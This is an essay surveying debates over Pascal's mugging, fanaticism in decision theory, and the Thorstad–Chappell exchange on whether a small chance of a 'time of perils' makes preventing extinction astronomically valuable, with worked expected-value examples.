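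Wilkinson thinks Pascal should hand over his wallet. He defends fanaticism, the view that for any probability above zero, some finite prize is large enough to make a gamble with that chance of winning it better than a guaranteed modest benefit. Most people who accept this view do so only because it follows from expected value theory, but Wilkinson's arguments don't assume that theory.

One of these uses the idea that doubling or halving all the stakes shouldn't change which option is better. Bounded utility violates it. With the function described earlier, a 99 per cent chance of saving 1,000 lives is much better than saving one life for certain. But if both numbers are a trillion times larger, saving a trillion for certain is better than a 99 per cent chance of saving a thousand trillion. Thresholds avoid this inconsistency, but they treat a tiny difference in probability as more important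 than almost any number of lives. Wilkinson considers both results more absurd than fanaticism. He also argues that people who reject fanaticism must let events in places like ancient Egypt affect their decisions, an argument he defended again in *Egyptology and Fanaticism* (2023).

The main objection to fanaticism is that it seems absurd. Wilkinson replies that our intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable. In one study he cites, jurors were as likely to convict someone on fingerprint evidence when the chance of a false match was one in 100 as when it was one in a million. In another, people wouldn't pay anything to insure against a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophic loss. These are clear mistakes, but defenders of low thresholds would agree that nobody should ignore a 1 per cent chance, so the studies are weak evidence about whether it is a mistake to ignore a chance of one in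 10 quadrillion.

*Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024), a philosophy blog post that replies to Beckstead and Thomas, suggests accepting none of the three defects. It argues that decision theory is only a tool, and that people can reasonably put it aside when it gives bad results for huge values, as most people do in practice. But this general point doesn't explain why the tool has broken in the particular case of someone who wants to act on a tiny chance of a huge disaster. The older answers also remain in dispute. In October 2025, writers on LessWrong were still posting essays on bounded utility and on thresholds for the mugging.

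### When is a real risk a mugging?

According to the EA Forum's article on *Pascal's mugging*, the term applies only if the stake is very high and the probability is also very small. People often call a charity or a policy a Pascal's mugging simply because a lot is at stake, but a large stake doesn't make the probability small. Yudkowsky dislikes this usage so much that he has said he regrets inventing the name.

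*AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* argues on this basis that the label doesn't fit AI. The writer asked people who work on AI safety how likely human extinction was in the next decade, and heard figures such as 10, 20 and 50 per cent. The writer doubts those numbers and would say maybe 1 per cent, but points out that even this is an ordinary probability, since about one person in a hundred has red hair and about one in a hundred people in the United States is in prison.

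*Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* goes further and says that societies routinely take precautions against one-in-a-million risks. Both comparisons are good reasons not to dismiss a probability just because it is small. They don't show that the risk from AI is as high as 1 per cent, or even one in a million. Thorstad, among other critics, has questioned such figures.

As with Matthews's donation, it also matters whether people mean the probability of the catastrophe or the probability that one person's action will change the outcome. In a comment on *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, someone who works in AI safety says that the strongest version of the objection is about how little a typical person can change the outcome, even if the risk is high. As a point about decisions, this is correct. Suppose astronomers find an asteroid with a 50 per cent chance of destroying the Earth, and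 a stranger offers to deflect it by magic for five dollars. Paying him would still be giving in to a mugging, even though the danger is real, because the chance that his magic works is tiny.

A contribution with a tiny chance of preventing a catastrophe is not necessarily a Pascal's mugging. In the earlier donation example, a billion dollars of safety research had a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing human extinction, so $1,000 had a one in a billion chance. If a million donors each ignored chances below one in a million, none of them would give their $1,000, and the research would lose all its funding. This is the splitting problem again, with donors instead of variants. Voters are in the same position, since an election matters even though each of them has very little chance of deciding it.

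It therefore makes sense to ask what everyone's contributions could achieve together, as well as what one more would add. A million payments to Bostrom's mugger would together have at most a 1 in 10 billion chance of working, even if each had a separate chance of success. The research in the example would have a 1 in 1,000 chance. But a donor who thinks the research as a whole has only a 1 in 10 billion chance can't justify it by comparing it to voting. And if the field already has all the money it can use, another $1,000 may achieve nothing.

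In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub asks a descendant of Pascal to buy him a pint. The stranger's argument uses no magic and relies on plausible facts about the long-term future and the small chance that everyday actions affect it. On Bostrom's estimate of 10⁵² future lives, even a 10⁻⁴⁰ chance that the drink helps humanity survive would be worth a trillion lives.

At that level, nobody can tell whether the drink is more likely to help or to do harm. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* gives the example of delaying a stranger on his way home, so that he and his wife conceive a different child, who becomes an extraordinary genius. The child could just as easily become a tyrant. A safety researcher who finds a fault in a reactor can't be certain that reporting it will help either, but she has a specific reason to think it will, and someone can check that reason. The man in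 the pub can point only to the size of the future, which is an equally good argument for refusing him the drink.

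## Thorstad and Chappell: is a 1 per cent chance enough?

Bostrom's estimate of 10⁵² future lives assumes that humanity survives long enough to live them. If every century carries a large risk of extinction, humanity almost certainly won't. David Thorstad, who gave the lowest estimate among the reviewers of Carlsmith's report, has argued since 2022 that this weakens the case for putting extinction risk ahead of problems such as poverty. Richard Yetter Chappell, another philosopher, replied in October 2025 that even a 1 per cent chance of a long and safe future is enough for that case to hold.

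### Why it matters whether the risk falls

Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, starts with a simple model by Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Every century has the same value and the same risk of extinction, r. The chance of surviving the next two centuries is (1 − r)², the chance of surviving three is (1 − r)³, and so on. Adding these chances gives the expected number of further centuries:

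(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + … = (1 − r)/r

A risk of 20 per cent gives four centuries, and a risk of 0.1 per cent gives 999.

Now suppose someone could remove all of this century's risk but none of the risk in later centuries. If the risk is 20 per cent a century, people would be certain to survive this century and could expect four more, so the expected total would rise from four centuries to five. If the risk is 0.1 per cent, the total would rise from 999 to 1,000. The gain is one century in both cases. A project that removed a tenth of this century's risk would add an expected tenth of a century, which is a great deal of human life but far less than 10⁵² lives.

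Thorstad also tested the assumption that later centuries are more valuable. Even if a century's value grows with the square of time, removing a tenth of a 20 per cent risk is worth only 4.5 times the value of the present century. The result changes much more assuming that the risk is high now but will become low if humanity survives the next few centuries. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis, after a phrase of the astronomer Carl Sagan.

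Suppose the danger lasts two centuries, with a 20 per cent risk in each. The chance of getting through both is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 per cent. Removing a tenth of this century's risk raises it to 0.82 × 0.8, or 65.6 per cent. The value of those extra 1.6 points depends on how long people can expect to survive afterwards:

| Later risk per century | Value of the project if the risk falls this far | Value if this has a 1% chance |
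|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1.6 centuries | 0.016 centuries |
| 1 in 10,000 | 160 centuries | 1.6 centuries |
| 1 in 100 million | 1.6 million centuries | 16,000 centuries |

The figures of 1.6 and 160 centuries are Thorstad's, and the last row extends his method to a lower risk. (His text pairs the 160 centuries with a later risk of 0.1 per cent, but his table and formula show that the risk should be 0.01 per cent.) If the dangerous period lasts 20 centuries instead of two, the 160 centuries drop to 3.

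### Chappell's argument

Thorstad's 2022 paper concluded that the time of perils hypothesis is "probably false". Chappell (2025), in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, answered that this isn't enough. Someone might be 99 per cent sure that the risk will stay at 20 per cent, and give a 1 per cent chance to the last row of the table. The constant-risk model then contributes about a tenth of a century to the project's expected value, and the other model contributes 16,000 centuries. If she becomes 99.9 per cent sure of constant risk, the other model still contributes 1,600 centuries. Chappell concludes that anyone who wants to show that little is at stake must show that the most favourable scenario is "not just unlikely, but vanishingly so".

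Chappell is right that "probably false" doesn't settle the matter. Thorstad later answered that academic readers already know how uncertainty works, and that he prefers to let them choose their own probabilities. But a reader of the 2022 paper could easily have missed how improbable the hypothesis would need to be. In *High risk, low reward* (2023), a later version of the paper, Thorstad says more cautiously that the hypothesis is "not well supported".

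However, a 1 per cent chance is enough only for some versions of the hypothesis. In the middle row of the table, it makes the project worth 1.6 centuries, sixteen times the constant-risk figure but not astronomical. A 1 per cent chance gives the project an enormous value only if the risk falls extremely far, and that requires more evidence than the claim that the risk will fall somewhat.

Chappell also makes an exception for cases where an opposite scenario cancels out the high stakes. TFD, the forum writer who criticised long lists of routes, thought this exception too narrow, because an expected value includes every possible outcome. A bell curve centred on zero, for example, includes huge positive values with small probabilities, but its average is zero. Chappell replied that a 1 per cent chance, taken by itself, creates a high expected stake, and that other high stakes could outweigh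 it. That is correct, but it means that someone who finds one promising scenario still has to weigh it against the others.

### Endless Christmas carols

Thorstad replied on 26 December 2025 in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*. He imagines a "time of carols", in which everyone in the future will spend their lives tied up and listening to Christmas carols, and a dictator called Carol who tortures all living beings for a very long time. A great deal would be at stake if either scenario were true, and anyone can invent endless others like them. Most must have very low probabilities because, as with the claims of the ten billion muggers, at most one can be true. Thorstad says he could happily give the time of carols a probability of less than 10⁻¹⁰⁰. He thinks a strong claim about the far future should also start with a tiny probability, and that anyone who wants to give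 it 1 per cent has to argue for that figure.

We can't tell which scenarios are improbable just from the fact that they exclude one another. A thousand mutually exclusive futures have an average probability of at most 0.1 per cent, but one of them could still be 60 per cent likely. How specific the scenarios are also matters. David Mathers, a commenter on Thorstad's post, compared the time of perils to predicting cars on Mars in 2120, and the time of carols to predicting a crate-stacking robot there nicknamed Carol.

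Mathers also pointed out that people generally want to avoid extinction and will probably keep trying to, whereas few will ever want endless carols. This gives us reason to treat the two scenarios differently. Thorstad's example does show that describing a high-stakes future isn't enough to justify giving it a 1 per cent chance, but Chappell agrees, since he dismisses Pascal's muggers in the same way.

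### Four claims in one

Thorstad's other objection is that the hypothesis combines several strong claims. The versions that make preventing extinction look enormously valuable often say that:

- the risk is startlingly high now, for example 10 to 20 per cent this century
- it will fall quickly, within a few centuries
- it will fall by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000
- it will then stay low, without exception, for perhaps a million or a billion years.

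Thorstad says it isn't obvious that the four claims together deserve a probability near 1 per cent, or even near 10⁻¹⁵. He doesn't repeat Silver's mistake, because he doesn't give the claims separate probabilities or multiply them. But a reader who did could easily make that mistake, because the claims depend heavily on one another.

For example, suppose she gives a 5 per cent chance that the risk falls ten-thousandfold within a few centuries, and a 3 per cent chance that it is at that low level for the million years after that. Multiplying these gives a 0.15 per cent chance of both. But the risk could hardly be that low for a million years unless it had fallen first, so both things happen in nearly all of the 3 per cent. The right answer is therefore close to 3 per cent, about twenty times higher. A change big enough to make extinction ten thousand times less likely might well last.

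Chappell doesn't need to claim that the risk is startlingly high now. In his earlier essay *x risk agnosticism*, he leans towards a risk of about 1 per cent this century. If we use 1 per cent instead of 20 per cent for both dangerous centuries, every value in the table becomes about sixteen times smaller. The bottom right figure is then about 1,000 centuries, which is still large.

The fall doesn't have to be sudden either. A commenter, tobycrisford, argued under Chappell's article that people who expect the risk to fall were the overconfident ones. If the risk is 1 in 1,000 in the 50th century and halves every century after that, it will be about 10⁻¹⁸ by the 100th, and nobody could know that. The commenter withdrew the objection after realising that the risk can fall much more slowly, in proportion to the number of centuries survived.

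Suppose, for example, that the risk is 20 per cent this century, 10 per cent in the next, 4 per cent in the fifth and 0.2 per cent in the hundredth. After a billion years, the risk per century would be 2 in 100 million, which isn't absurdly small for a species that had already survived ten million centuries. The expected number of centuries survived over that time would be about 430,000, and removing a tenth of this century's risk would add more than 10,000.

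None of this shows that the risk will fall. Thorstad points out that people who think it is high usually blame new technology, and future technology will probably be even more powerful. But a long future doesn't require all four claims on his list to be true.

### Six chances of 1 per cent

Thorstad also argues that people can't keep appealing to small chances, because every appeal makes the expected value smaller. Giving one doubtful claim a 1 per cent chance divides the value by 100. If an argument needs six such claims, and each has a 1 per cent chance given the ones before, the value shrinks by a factor of a trillion:

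0.01⁶ = 10⁻¹²

Whether this defeats an argument depends on the number it starts with. Thorstad's other target was the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, who had criticised his work earlier that month in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (2025). In a passage Thorstad quotes, the blogger gives Bostrom's estimate of 10⁵² lives a 0.01 per cent chance of being right, and calculates that lowering the risk of extinction by 10⁻²⁰ would still create 10²⁸ lives. Multiplying that by 1 per cent six more times would leave 10¹⁶.

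Others start with much lower estimates. Chappell quotes the philosophers Hilary Greaves and Christian Tarsney on how people who give priority to the far future compare their best projects with the best ones for people alive now. Some think their projects are at least 10,000 times as valuable, and others think the ratio is 10 or less. Multiplying by 1 per cent twice would cancel a 10,000-fold advantage, and doing so a third time would make the far-future project a hundredth as valuable as its rival.

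The same reduction applies to probabilities. Thorstad quotes an estimate by Greaves and the philosopher William MacAskill that a billion dollars of well-chosen spending has at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing an AI catastrophe. That is well above the discounting threshold of 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ that Bradley Monton proposed. Multiplying 1 in 100,000 by six factors of 1 per cent would reduce it to 10⁻¹⁷, one-fiftieth of the threshold.

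This objection is strongest when the claims are unrelated. Whether people will settle other stars has no bearing on whether it is right to act on tiny chances of enormous gains, and Thorstad complains that Bentham's Bulldog appealed to small probabilities on both kinds of question within three days. But when claims are related, the chance that all of them are true can be much higher. If the first of six claims has a 1 per cent chance and each of the others has an even chance once the earlier ones are true, the chance that all six are true is 1 in 3,200, compared with one in a trillion for six independent claims at 1 per cent each. Thorstad accepts that a single appeal to a small chance may be reasonable, and Chappell's argument about falling risk needs only one.

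### Who has to defend a number?

Chappell complained that Thorstad had misread him. He said his article was about how expected value works, and the 1 per cent was an illustration for readers who already found the scenario credible. He also rejected the idea that a sceptic's low probability is the default. He argued that people disagree about which claims are implausible to begin with, so each side has to give the other a reason to change its mind.

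Chappell found some of Thorstad's own views very hard to believe. He says Thorstad seems to assume that people could not possibly settle other star systems within the next two thousand years, and that Thorstad calls the idea that superintelligent AI might greatly improve safety "gag-inducingly counterintuitive". Chappell thinks nobody knows enough about future technology to be so sure. The accuracy requirement applies here, and to the constant-risk model too. At a constant risk of 20 per cent a century, the chance of surviving for a billion years is about 10 to the power of −969,000. Only someone practically certain that the risk will never fall could reach a number like that. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a forum critique of Thorstad, quotes Nick Beckstead's view that either a very high or a very low probability of surviving that long would be overconfident.

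Chappell adds that people who refuse to give a probability effectively give the scenario no weight. That is true if they leave it out of the calculation, but Thorstad isn't refusing, since he says that the probability is tiny unless someone argues otherwise. Anthony DiGiovanni, a commenter on Chappell's article, defends imprecise estimates, which give a range instead of a single number. Someone might think that a project's expected effect on the far future lies anywhere between a large harm and a large benefit. If her estimate were exactly zero, a small extra benefit would make the project worthwhile. With such a wide range, a small extra benefit wouldn't be enough, so her position is different from choosing zero.

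### Reasons to expect the risk to fall

In his earlier essay, Chappell offers positive reasons for giving the hypothesis some weight. People might spread so far across the stars that a disaster in one region couldn't reach the others in time. Or an AI that shares human values might improve our defences more than our weapons, for instance by watching everyone for signs of a planned attack. He calls both possibilities speculative and admits his estimates of this century's risk are "basically made-up numbers".

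In a 2022 paper, Thorstad answers the argument about space by distinguishing natural disasters from those people cause. Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts the natural risk this century at only 1 in 10,000, compared with 1 in 6 for all existential risks. This reply works better against a plan for a Mars colony than against Chappell's scenario, in which the settlements are too far apart for any disaster to spread.

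But the distances create a different problem. A commenter under *Space settlement and the time of perils* thinks settling other stars is so difficult that, if the risk is high, humanity will probably die out first. If settlement takes 20 centuries, a risk of 20 per cent a century leaves only a 1.2 per cent chance of surviving long enough. With Chappell's 1 per cent, the chance is 82 per cent. So the argument about space works much better for someone who thinks the present risk is fairly low.

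The 2022 paper sets the argument about AI aside in a footnote because that argument raises too many questions to deal with there. So Thorstad's objections to the other reasons for optimism, such as growing wisdom or richer societies spending more on safety, can't justify giving the whole hypothesis a tiny probability. But Chappell says little about how such an AI would come about. People would have to build an AI powerful enough to police the world and keep that AI from becoming a catastrophe itself, which is the problem Carlsmith and Soares were arguing about.

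Besides the difficulty of ruling the scenario out, Chappell points to two ways the risk could fall, both of which people have an obvious motive to pursue. That makes 1 per cent a reasonable figure for the broad claim that the risk will eventually become low enough for a very long future. It gives much less support to the same figure for a very long future that also contains 10⁵⁰ people.

### The exchange in 2026

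By late April 2026, Chappell was having a similar argument with another forum user, who thought that preventing extinction in the next decade might achieve very little even if the future could be enormous. If the work delayed extinction by only one second, ten billion people would gain about 317 years of life in total. The user expected any effect on the chance of a very large future to shrink faster than the size of that future grows. Chappell replied that this was again just one model, and that being 99 per cent sure of it would not make the overall stakes low.

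The user answered with an example about averaging models. Suppose we ask seven-year-olds how gravity weakens with distance. Sixty per cent choose the correct rule, the square of the distance, while 20 per cent choose the 20th power and 20 per cent the 200th. The average of their answers is about the 45th power. Even if we give each wrong answer a weight of only 3.3 per cent, the average is about the 9th power, which is still badly wrong. A weight that looks modest can still let a bad model determine the result, so its size needs evidence too.

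Chappell said this sounded like his own response to Pascal's mugging, which is to treat a promise as less likely the more it offers. He found the astronomical stakes of preventing extinction much more credible than a mugger's promise, but had little to add for someone who didn't share that judgement. The user had seen no data-based estimate of how much any project would raise the chance of an astronomically valuable future.
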